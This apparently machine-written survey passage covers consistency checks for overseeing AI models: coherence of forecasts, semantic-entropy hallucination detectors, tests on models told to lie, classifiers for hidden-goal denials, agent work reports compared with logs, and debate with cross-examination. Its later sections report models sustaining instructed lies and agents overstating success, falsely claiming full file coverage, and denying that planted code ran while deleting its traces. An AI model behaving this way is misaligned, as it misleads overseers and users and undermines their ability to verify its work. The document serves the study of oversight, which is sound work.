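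The result holds for far more than pairs of opposites. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, build on work by Bruno de Finetti, who used squared error. A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they really believe. Predd and colleagues proved that for any continuous proper rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a better total score in every possible outcome. Any change to a coherent forecast makes the total worse in at least one outcome, so choosing a change requires knowledge of the world. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, showed that a condition weaker than continuity is enough for the result.

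### When consistency is too strict

Suppose a model writes a report containing 100 claims and is 99% confident of each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The model could reasonably assert every claim and add that the report probably contains a mistake. Yet those 101 statements cannot all be true. This is the preface paradox, named after authors who apologise in a preface for the errors that must remain in their book.

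A checker that treats every statement as either true or false would correctly flag this report, but the flag doesn't identify anything the model should change. Deleting the warning would mislead readers, and deleting a claim would remove something that is 99% likely to be true.

Stating probabilities removes the conflict. If errors are independent, a 99% probability for each claim is consistent with a 63% probability that at least one is false. Without independence, the second figure could be anything from 1% to 100%. It would be close to 1% if the claims were nearly always right or wrong together because they all came from one reliable source.

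Strictness makes more sense for small sets of claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* gives an argument about two claims that cannot both be true. Suppose a true belief earns one point, a false belief loses two, and suspending judgment scores zero. Believing both claims scores at most 1 − 2 = −1, so suspending judgment on both is always better. The argument doesn't extend to the long report. If one of its 101 statements is false, believing them all scores 100 − 2 = 98.

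A consistency relation can also fail when a forecast influences the event. If a trusted model's forecast that a bank will probably collapse is published, customers may withdraw their money and cause the collapse. The bank may survive if the published forecast is that it is safe. Either forecast could be accurate once published, so contradictory answers from copies of the model asked in parallel would not prove an error. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't account for this.

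### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

The argument from accuracy gives a forecaster a reason to be coherent only if its forecasts are supposed to be accurate. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether language models meet this condition. They call something irrational if it breaks norms that apply to it, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if the norms don't apply to it at all, as with a toaster.

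They argue against applying the norms to some models by distinguishing belief from other mental states. A false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are good or bad according to how well they help it predict, so an inaccurate picture of the world would not be a defect if it produced better predictions. Such a model should continue an astronomy textbook and a flat-earth blog in incompatible ways, because their writers would.

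Most models in use have had further training, often on human ratings of their answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the ratings reward truthfulness, truth can become part of what a model's internal states are for, and those states can then be beliefs. They conclude that coherence norms apply to only some language models.

One objection is that human raters reward answers that look true to them, even when those answers are false. The argument also assumes that the model's internal states represent the world, which is disputed.

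An overseer can use consistency checks without settling whether models have beliefs. An encyclopedia has no beliefs, yet a contradiction between two of its entries still reveals an error. The question matters more for explaining a contradiction, which may be a sign of confusion about the world if the model has beliefs, but may only show that the two prompts resembled different kinds of text if it doesn't.

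### Measuring inconsistency as a trading profit

Real forecasts are never perfectly coherent, so a checker needs to separate trivial gaps from serious ones. Fluri and colleagues used a different formula for each check, which makes the scores hard to compare. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster as a single measure for all checks.

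The forecaster's probabilities are the opening prices in an imaginary market, and a trader can move them. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p₀ to p earns log p − log p₀ if the claim is true and log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) if it is false. The prices must be adjustable because a trader could make unlimited money from fixed ones. The arbitrage metric V is the highest profit the trader can guarantee.

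For negation, let a be the forecaster's probability for the claim and b its probability for the negation. The trader moves the prices to p and 1 − p. The total profit is:

- 2 log p − log(a(1 − b)) if the claim is true
- 2 log(1 − p) − log((1 − a)b) if the claim is false

Raising p increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is highest where they are equal. Solving for p and substituting it back gives the formula in the paper's appendix:

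V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If the forecaster gives 0.6 to both the claim and its negation, V is about 0.04. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is at least 0.01, which is roughly the value for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. For the earlier pair of 0.8 and 0.5, V is about 0.105, and the trader's best prices are 0.667 and 0.333. These differ slightly from 0.65 and 0.35 because the market uses logarithms instead of squared errors.

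The metric is higher for the same gap when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. The pairs (0.89, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.6) both miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but V is about 0.057 for the first pair, more than five times as high as for the second. In the first pair, the 0.89 implies an 11% chance that the claim is false, while the 0.01 implies a 1% chance, a difference that would matter to someone deciding whether to buy insurance.

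Because the payments are differences in logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule, the profit V is also the amount by which the trader's prices are guaranteed to improve on the forecaster's total score.

Paleka and colleagues use a second measure, the frequentist metric. It compares the forecaster with one that runs a random simulation of the world many times and counts how often each event occurs. Even that forecaster's probabilities would vary a little by chance, so the metric measures how many standard deviations the observed inconsistency is from what chance would produce.

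### Does consistency predict accuracy?

If consistent forecasters also tend to be accurate, an overseer could use consistency to choose between forecasters long before the events occur. To test this, Paleka and colleagues needed questions whose answers they knew but the models did not. They collected 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, and used a language model to write 2,621 more from news articles. They used 1,000 of the generated questions for the comparison. All the events took place in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. The answer to questions written from news stories tends to be "yes", so the researchers also changed the people or places in some of them. A model with web access then determined the answers, with an error rate below 5% in the researchers' tests.

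GPT-4o combined these questions into sets for ten checks. From "Will A happen?" and "Will B happen?", for example, it wrote "Will both happen?" and "Will B happen, given that A does?" A model rated the combinations for relevance, to avoid pairing unrelated topics such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice production. Another step rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relationship. The forecasters then answered every question separately.

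The study covered eight models, with and without instructions to reason step by step. Even o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of the website questions and 52% of the news questions. The table shows the correlation between each forecaster's inconsistency, measured by the arbitrage metric, and its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency and error rise together perfectly, and one near 0 would make the check useless as a guide to accuracy.

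| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule extended to three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "A and B" lies within the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" lies within the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

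One reason for the differences may be that some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks. It fails the rule in the first row, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. It would fail only three of the ten checks, and those three had the highest correlations on the news questions. But one of the three had a correlation of only 0.20 on the website questions, so this explanation is incomplete.

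The figure of 0.92 needs caution because it is the highest of 40 correlations, counting both metrics and both sets of questions, and comes from a small group of related models. Part of any correlation also arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, the researchers used the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, which correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined consistency score had slightly higher correlations under the arbitrage metric. Under the frequentist metric, its correlations were clearly higher, at 0.85 and 0.66.

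Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks built from questions about events up to 2028. Until then, nobody can test whether the correlation holds for longer-term forecasts, where an overseer would most need it.

### Does making forecasts consistent improve them?

A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models does not show that making one model more consistent would make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that generates related questions, gets GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for all of them, and returns the price that the trader would have chosen. The program can repeat the process on its own results.

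The program needs several rounds because one may not make the model's answers consistent. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program pairs each question with its next rewording, so after one round the first two versions still get different answers, about 0.55 and 0.65. With more rounds, GPT-4o-mini became more consistent on the checks that the program used, but neither its consistency on other checks nor the accuracy of its forecasts reliably improved.

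The reverse approach, training for accuracy and then measuring consistency, has worked better in at least one case. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles. They rewarded correct answers and well-judged confidence, but not consistency. The model became more accurate, and its long-term predictions also became more consistent.

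In the most recent study, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026, plus roughly six related questions for each, such as its opposite. This newer forecaster was still far from coherent. Its probabilities for a question and its opposite should add up to 1, but the total was typically off by about 0.22. The researchers then compared several ways of correcting the forecasts, scoring accuracy only on the original questions. Negative numbers are improvements.

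| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in monotonicity violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Tell GPT-5.1 to reconcile the probabilities | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Train a smaller model to revise the forecasts | −9.3% | −83% |
| The same, without a penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −37% |
| The same, without seeing GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |

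Moving to the nearest coherent probabilities helped only slightly, and it could have made the scores worse. The theorem's guarantee covers the total error on all the related questions, but the researchers scored only the original ones. In their example, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the correction moves the first forecast away from the right answer, even though the total squared distance from the truth falls.

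When GPT-5.1 revised its forecasts to be perfectly consistent, they got worse. In that test it saw the questions and the probabilities, but not the reasons behind them. When the researchers also gave it the reasons, but didn't list the rules to enforce, its Brier score improved by 5.8%.

The trained model was the most accurate, but the penalty for inconsistency doesn't seem to be the reason. Removing the penalty made no significant difference to accuracy, and neither did replacing the related questions with ten separate forecasts of the original question. Taking away GPT-5.1's reasoning removed most of the improvement. When two probabilities conflict, the evidence behind each one helps a reader decide which to change.

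## Do contradictions between sessions expose invention and lying?

A model that hasn't learned who designed a bridge may invent a name, then invent a different one in a new session. A model that has learned the designer's name but is instructed to give another can repeat the same false name every time. Repeating a question should therefore catch inventions more easily than lies. Experiments mostly support this, but models repeat some honest mistakes every time, and some models instructed to lie drop the lie when asked again.

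### Sampling the same question

In 2023, Manakul and colleagues published SelfCheckGPT, an early method for detecting invented claims. It samples more answers to the same prompt and measures how far they support or contradict each sentence of the original answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the method works because a model's answers agree more when it knows the subject. The method needs only text, so it can be used on commercial models whose internals are private.

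Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy in the same year. It measures how widely the sampled answers spread, after grouping those that mean the same thing. Two answers usually go in one group if each entails the other, as "1932" and "It opened in 1932" do. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead converts each answer into a list of numbers and groups answers whose lists are similar enough, which also works across languages. If p(Cₖ) is the share of answers in group Cₖ, the entropy is:

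H = −Σₖ p(Cₖ) ln p(Cₖ)

Suppose we ask a model "When did the bridge open?" in ten sessions, and the answer is 1932 in five, 1934 in three and 1928 in two. The entropy of the answers is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609, or about 1.03.

| Ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten say 1932 | 0 |
| Nine say 1932, one says 1934 | 0.33 |
| Five say 1932, three say 1934, two say 1928 | 1.03 |
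| Ten different years | 2.30 |

The overseer flags any question whose entropy is above a chosen threshold. This simple version counts answers, while the fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, and so needs access to those probabilities.

Entropy measures only how much the answers disagree, which can mislead an overseer who wants to check one particular claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) sorts 25 sampled answers by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy across the three groups. The entropy is zero whether all 25 answers support the claim or all 25 contradict it, so an overseer who uses this version should also look at which group the answers fall into.

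Recent results for these methods vary widely. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for methods like SelfCheckGPT, where guessing would score 0.5. A detector that combined 31 signals, including semantic entropy, reached 0.825. The comparison used the new detector's own benchmark, which may favour it. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors under the same conditions on 17 datasets and found that their effectiveness depended on both the task and the model. Access to a model's internal states raised the best scores but didn't reliably improve results. Gathering the evidence, such as the extra answers, often took up much of the computation.

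### Wrong answers that never change

Part of the variation may come from the kinds of mistakes in each test set. Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) separated errors that vary between samples from self-consistent errors, which the model repeats whenever it is asked. They first recorded the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable next word. If that answer was wrong, they drew 15 more with some randomness, and classed the error as self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. The test can misclassify an error that occasionally varies, because a model that gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten has a 21% chance of repeating it in all 15 samples.

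The researchers counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. The models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on four models, using a separate test set for each kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models and the two subjects. The classifiers in the last two rows were trained on one subject and tested on the other, which is closer to an overseer's position than training and testing on the same subject.

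| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal states | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

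Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that vary between samples and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. On self-consistent errors it often did worse than guessing, probably because the samples sometimes vary even when the original answer is correct. When every error in the test set has almost no entropy, the detector ranks some correct answers as more suspicious than the errors.

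Comparison with a second model helps because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues' method feeds the first model's answer to a second model, which processes it without generating its own answer. One small classifier is applied to the first model's internal states and another to the second's, and the final score is a weighted average of their outputs.

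Some of the improvement may come from the second model being more capable. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, the classifier scored 0.825 using that model's own states. Adding the states of Llama 3.1 70B raised the score to 0.879, but the classifier scored 0.874 with the Llama states alone. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama instead raised the score only to 0.845. That smaller gain is more relevant to an overseer of the most capable model available, who has no stronger model to consult. The classifiers also need training questions with known answers and access to both models' internals.

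### Follow-up questions for models with instructions to lie

To stay consistent, a liar has to remember the false story as well as the truth. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this. They wrote 600 trivia, translation and arithmetic questions and kept those that each model answered correctly under normal conditions. They then told the model to give misleading answers, keep track of its false claims and maintain them if the user asked more. After each deceptive answer, they gave the model an unrelated task and then a follow-up question that reworded or built on the first question.

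For most models, the researchers tried the instruction both in the system prompt, which an operator writes before the conversation begins, and in the user's first message. The table shows selected results, and its last column gives the share of all initial lies that the model both continued and kept consistent.

| Model and place of the instruction | Deceptive first answers | Deceptive again at the follow-up | Consistent, among those deceptive twice | Initial lies sustained |
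|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, system prompt | 383 of 543 | 349 | 263 (75%) | 69% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 309 of 583 | 226 | 198 (88%) | 64% |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 244 of 583 | 198 | 173 (87%) | 71% |
| o1-preview, user's message | 178 of 571 | 83 | 50 (60%) | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, system prompt | 463 of 580 | 34 | 16 (47%) | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, system prompt | 543 of 553 | 46 | 24 (52%) | 4% |

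The consistency rates of 75% for o1 and about 87% for GPT-4o exclude every case in which the model stopped lying. If the model stopped by telling the truth, its two answers contradict each other, which an overseer could notice. On that assumption, one follow-up question would expose roughly a third of the lies by o1 and GPT-4o, and over 95% of those by Gemini and Llama. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that Gemini and Llama struggled to combine the instruction with their earlier answer. If so, more capable models may be harder to catch.

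These questions all came within one conversation, so the model could read its earlier lie before answering. The experiment didn't test separate sessions, where the model would have to repeat the same lie without seeing the first. A flat denial, such as "I didn't delete the file", is easy to repeat, but a false account of what happened to the file is harder because the model has to make up the details each time, and those may vary as other inventions do.

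Lying on instruction is also only a proxy for lying that a model does for its own reasons. In the experiment, the instruction supplied the reason to lie and told the model to be consistent, and most of the topics were trivial. A model with its own reason to deceive might lie rarely, choose claims that are hard to check, or take more care to stay consistent. The experiment doesn't show how often models do any of these things. Willingness to lie on instruction is still a practical problem. Anthropic reports that its 2026 model Mythos 5.1 complies more often than its recent predecessors with system prompts that ask it to assert claims it knows to be false.

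*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) looks for deception in models that have not been told to lie. The model answers a question about a long chain of connections with one link missing, then a simpler question that depends on the same missing link. If it consistently gets the simple question right and the long one wrong, it seems to have the information about the missing link but not use it in the longer answer. The paper calls this partial evidence of deception, but the long question may also be too difficult for the model.

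### When two models give the same denial

To decide whether a false statement is a lie, an overseer needs to know what the model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the question of intent by defining a knowing falsehood. A response r from model M contains one if it asserts some statement s while the model believes that s is false:

Bel_M(¬s | C)

C is everything that comes before the response in the transcript. The researchers accept three kinds of evidence that the model holds the belief: clear evidence in the transcript, such as a tool result, the answer the model gives once any pressure to say otherwise is removed, or training that the model could not have done well on without learning the fact. They call a falsehood contextual if the transcript alone provides the evidence, and introspective otherwise.

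Comparing texts can expose contextual falsehoods, but it may never expose an introspective one. If two models both deny having a certain hidden goal and only one has it, their transcripts can still be identical, and each model can repeat its denial in every session without contradicting itself.

One way around this is to examine the model's internal states while it answers a follow-up question. In *"Did you lie?"*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained classifiers on these states as a model answered yes or no to whether it had lied in its last message. The median score across models was 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. When the question was whether the answer had been honest or truthful, the score was 0.79. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, such classifiers failed in the earlier study when a model had a hidden goal.

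Hollinsworth and colleagues trained more powerful classifiers on a larger set of contextual falsehoods and tested them on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The classifiers separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC of at least 0.90 for five of the models, but only 0.63 for the worst. A simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared its probability of admitting the falsehood with its probability of denying it. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for a new type of classifier they had designed. The probabilities behind a denial can therefore reveal that it is false even when its wording stays the same.

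### Comparing an agent's report with its records

Contextual falsehoods are easier to check when the model works as an agent, running commands and using other tools to complete a task. Software can log every tool call, and the overseer can compare the log with the agent's final report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) adds the agent's initial plan as a third record and translates all three into the same six types of action so that software can compare them. A difference between the plan and the log may only mean that the agent had good reason to change its plan, but the report should match what the agent did.

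*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service. A file counted as read if the agent's tool results included even one line unique to it. By this generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A language model then compared each report with the list of files read.

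| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed full coverage | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 409 | 213 | 152 |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, but only the reports that claimed full coverage contradict the log. A contradiction check would catch 8 of Grok-4.6's 62 misleading reports and miss the other 54, which contain no false statements about coverage. An overseer could reduce this problem by requiring the agent to list every file and mark whether it had read each one. The agent would then have to admit the gap, make a false entry that the log contradicts, or leave the list visibly incomplete.

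Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that wrongly claimed full coverage missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. The study doesn't establish rates for agents in general, because it used only five tasks, which the researchers designed to require thorough reading.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from developers' real work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. It also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent sent a fix and reported the system as "deployed and healthy", but the health check result came from the previous version. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told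 the user that it should start normally, but it froze when the user tried it.

The plugin's log doesn't contradict the report, because the test did pass, but it also doesn't show that the plugin works in the real program. Checking for contradictions is therefore too lenient here. A stricter consistency relation would require the log to support each claim.

Yang and colleagues built a detector of this kind using GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the types of false claim they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims with 91% precision. When given only a one-line request to look for such claims, the same model caught 60% with 79% precision. These figures imply that about a fifth of the tested claims were unfaithful, so the precision doesn't depend on an artificially balanced test set. However, the researchers scored the detector against their own annotations, and they acknowledge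 that it may share some of their errors.

Developers have documented similar behaviour in their own models. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic screened 886 sessions in which a near-final version of Mythos 5 was used for everyday work. The most common problem, found 41 times, was stating unverified guesses as fact. Claude did the screening, so it may have missed some cases. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 is more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026) puts the rate of behaviour that users would strongly object to at about 1 in 400 tasks, and its examples include made-up research results. That rate can't be compared with Yang and colleagues' 37%, which counts only false or unsupported claims but includes minor ones.

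An overseer making any of these comparisons needs logs that the agent can't change. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests in which agents could unknowingly run planted code. In three of the 13 final reports that mentioned the security problem, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times. In some runs the agent had also deleted or overwritten the file that the code left behind, so the final state of the workspace was unreliable evidence.

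Even an accurate log can contain a tool's mistake. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) gives the example of a calculator that returns 29 when the right answer is 30. If the model continues with 30, its work contradicts the log but is correct. A checker that treats every departure from a tool's output as a false report would penalise the model for correcting the error.

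## What does questioning separate copies of a model add to debate?

An overseer can check an agent's report against its log, which is a record outside the model. When no such record exists, the overseer can question several copies of the model and compare their answers. Researchers call this cross-examination when it is part of a debate.

Separation matters because a copy that cannot see the other questions cannot adjust its answer to them. Suppose a model reports annual sales of 1,200 units, but the true quarterly figures are 250, 280, 300 and 320, which total 1,150. The overseer has time to check only one quarter against the accounts. In a single conversation, the overseer asks for the second quarter, tells the model that its answer matches the accounts, and then asks for the other three. The model can answer 280 to the first question and add the missing 50 to a later answer to make the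 total 1,200.

Now suppose the overseer asks four copies for one quarter each. No copy can predict which quarter the overseer will look up, so each must answer as if all four figures were already fixed. If all four give the true figures, the total contradicts the annual report. If the figures add up to 1,200, at least one is false, and looking up a quarter at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false one.

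The overseer could get the same protection by asking for all four figures in writing before choosing one to look up. But a long piece of work may have millions of steps, too many for anyone to read. With separate copies, an overseer can ask about any part of the story and ignore the rest.

Separate copies of a model need the same instructions and, ideally, the same random choices, or honest copies may give different answers by chance. Copies can also share a self-consistent error or all produce the same false story, so the overseer has to check at least one part of the story against something outside the model.

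### A debate about one step

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano added cross-examination to debate in 2020. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras then studied how much work debate requires. In the original 2018 theory of debate, the honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to win, which no real model could carry out. In "doubly-efficient" debate, an honest debater does little more work than the task requires, and the judge does far less.

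The debate is about a procedure with T steps, some of which call for a human judgment, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear. Debater A claims that the procedure ends in "yes", and debater B disputes this. In the simplest version, the same question to a human always gets the same answer. The debate then has three steps:

1. A writes out the result of every step.
2. B names one step that A got wrong, and the earlier results that this step depends on.
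3. The judge reads only those results and checks whether the named step follows from them. If it does, A wins. If not, B wins.

If A's claim is true, A can write out the procedure correctly, and any step B names will pass. If the claim is false, A's version must contain a wrong step. B can find one by running the procedure and looking for the first step where the two versions differ. Everything before that step is correct, so the step must be wrong.

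The protocol is therefore complete (true claims pass) and sound (false claims fail). These guarantees hold for an honest debater against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power.

Without cross-examination, the debaters must search for the error together. A describes the state of the procedure at the halfway point, B says which half contains the error, and they repeat this within that half until one step remains. A procedure with a million steps takes about 20 rounds, and in each round the judge must check a full description of the procedure's memory. The table shows how fast the work grows, where S is the size of that memory and l is the length of one question to a human.

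| | Without cross-examination | With cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Work for each honest debater | T log T | T log T |
| Work for the judge | S log T | l log T |
| Human judgments | A fixed number | A fixed number |

Cross-examination therefore saves more of the judge's time than of the human's. The saving is large when S is much bigger than l, for example when a procedure must keep a whole contract in memory but each question concerns one sentence.

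A developer can run several copies of the model, or remove the earlier messages and ask the same copy again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend the human judgments mainly for training, when the two debaters learn by competing. After training, the developer trusts A's answer unless B objects, and no human takes part.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. At least one debater must argue honestly and be able to run the whole procedure. Both must be able to predict accurately what a human would say at each step. The work must also have a written version that people could check in full if they had enough time. The theory treats human judgment as the standard of correctness, so it offers no protection if people are reliably wrong about some kind of question.

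### When people disagree

Human judgments vary. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a review of research on whether caffeine improves learning leaves out any study with a clear flaw in its methods, but experts may disagree about whether a study has such a flaw. In this version of the debate, A therefore states the probability that a human would call the study flawed, and a random draw determines which verdict to use.

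The draw has to be fair even though neither debater trusts the other. Each debater asks a separate copy of its opponent for a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and keep only the decimal part. If A's probability is 0.75 and the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the sum is 1.43 and the result is 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the review treats the study as flawed. As long as one number is truly random and the other does not depend on it, neither side can control the result.

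B can stop the debate at any step by disputing A's probability. The judge then asks a sample of people whether the study is flawed. If the share who say yes is close enough to 0.75, A wins, and otherwise B wins.

The number of people required depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final conclusion is to small shifts in human opinion. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final conclusion shifts by at most K points. The number of judgments grows with K² and doesn't otherwise depend on the length of the procedure. The method saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps, but for some procedures K is as large as the number of steps.

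The number of judgments is fixed but can still be very large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require the judge to measure opinion to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million judgments on the disputed question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not choose the constants for practical use, and their computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. Even with that many judgments, the theorem guarantees only that a true claim wins at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%, so the debaters would have to repeat the debate and take the majority result.

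### What judges notice

Experiments with real judges have mostly studied the value of an opponent. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises three studies from 2023 and 2024 with human or model judges. Judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant model had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

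In one of these studies, many of the errors people made with a lone adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A contradiction check may miss this, as with the agents that didn't mention gaps in their reviews. An opponent can point to evidence that the adviser left out, but a second copy of the adviser may leave it out too.

Another experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe raises doubts about the final stage of cross-examination, in which the judge looks at only one part of an argument. Saunders and colleagues (2020) showed each judge a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Even a short step may be hard to judge without the rest of the argument.

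These experiments are only indirect evidence about cross-examination, because they did not compare separate copies with copies that could see each other's answers. Some recent research uses "debate" for a method without this separation. In the version that *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) uses as a comparison, three copies read each other's answers and revise their own over two rounds, and the system treats agreement as a sign of confidence. These copies may agree because one has persuaded the others, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between copies that never communicated.

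### If no debater is honest

Debate protects the judge only if one side tells the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that this condition may be unrealistic. The two models also need similar abilities and a reason to compete, and the method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Two copies of one model have equal abilities, but if training has given both a reason to deceive the judge, they might defend the same false answer.

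Computer scientists have long known how an untrusted program can prove a result to a much weaker program by answering a series of unpredictable questions. The standard methods for this require a full mathematical description of the task, so they don't work when the task relies on a "black box" whose inner workings nobody can describe, such as human judgment or a web search.

No method can handle every task of this kind efficiently. If a conclusion depends on a million human judgments and changing any one of them would reverse it, a dishonest model needs to misreport only one. An overseer would have to check nearly all the judgments to have a good chance of finding the misreported one.

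Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust computations, in which the conclusion stays the same even if a small share ε of the human answers change. For example, if 1,000 people vote 620 to 380 in favor of yes and 119 of the majority switch sides, yes still wins 501 to 499. To claim that the majority did not vote yes, a model has to misreport at least 120 votes, or 12%. If the overseer picks 37 votes independently at random and checks them with the voters, the chance of missing every false one is 0.88³⁷, or just under 1%.

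With a million voters and the same 62% majority, 37 checks would still be enough. The number of human judgments depends on ε, not on the size of the task. For a given level of confidence, it is proportional to 1/ε, so a conclusion that is half as robust needs about twice as many checks.

In most tasks, the model also has to show that its conclusion follows from the human answers. Chen and colleagues have the model answer every question that the task would put to a human. The rest of the task is then ordinary computation, for which standard proof methods work. To check the model's answers, the overseer asks people a random sample of the questions and compares their answers with the model's.

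When some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, the number of human judgments also grows with the number of layers of questions. A cryptographic version avoids this growth, but it is secure only against a model that lacks the computing power to break the cryptography.

Robustness is a strong assumption, but Chen and colleagues argue that it suits human judgment. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on every answer being right would not mean much. A developer can also make a task more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This won't help if the whole group makes the same mistake, or if the conclusion depends on a single fact.

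The same paper also covers a black box that follows a low-degree polynomial, an equation whose values at different points constrain each other. The overseer then needs to consult the black box only once. A database can be converted into this form, but there is little reason to think human judgment follows such an equation.

### Rewinding the model

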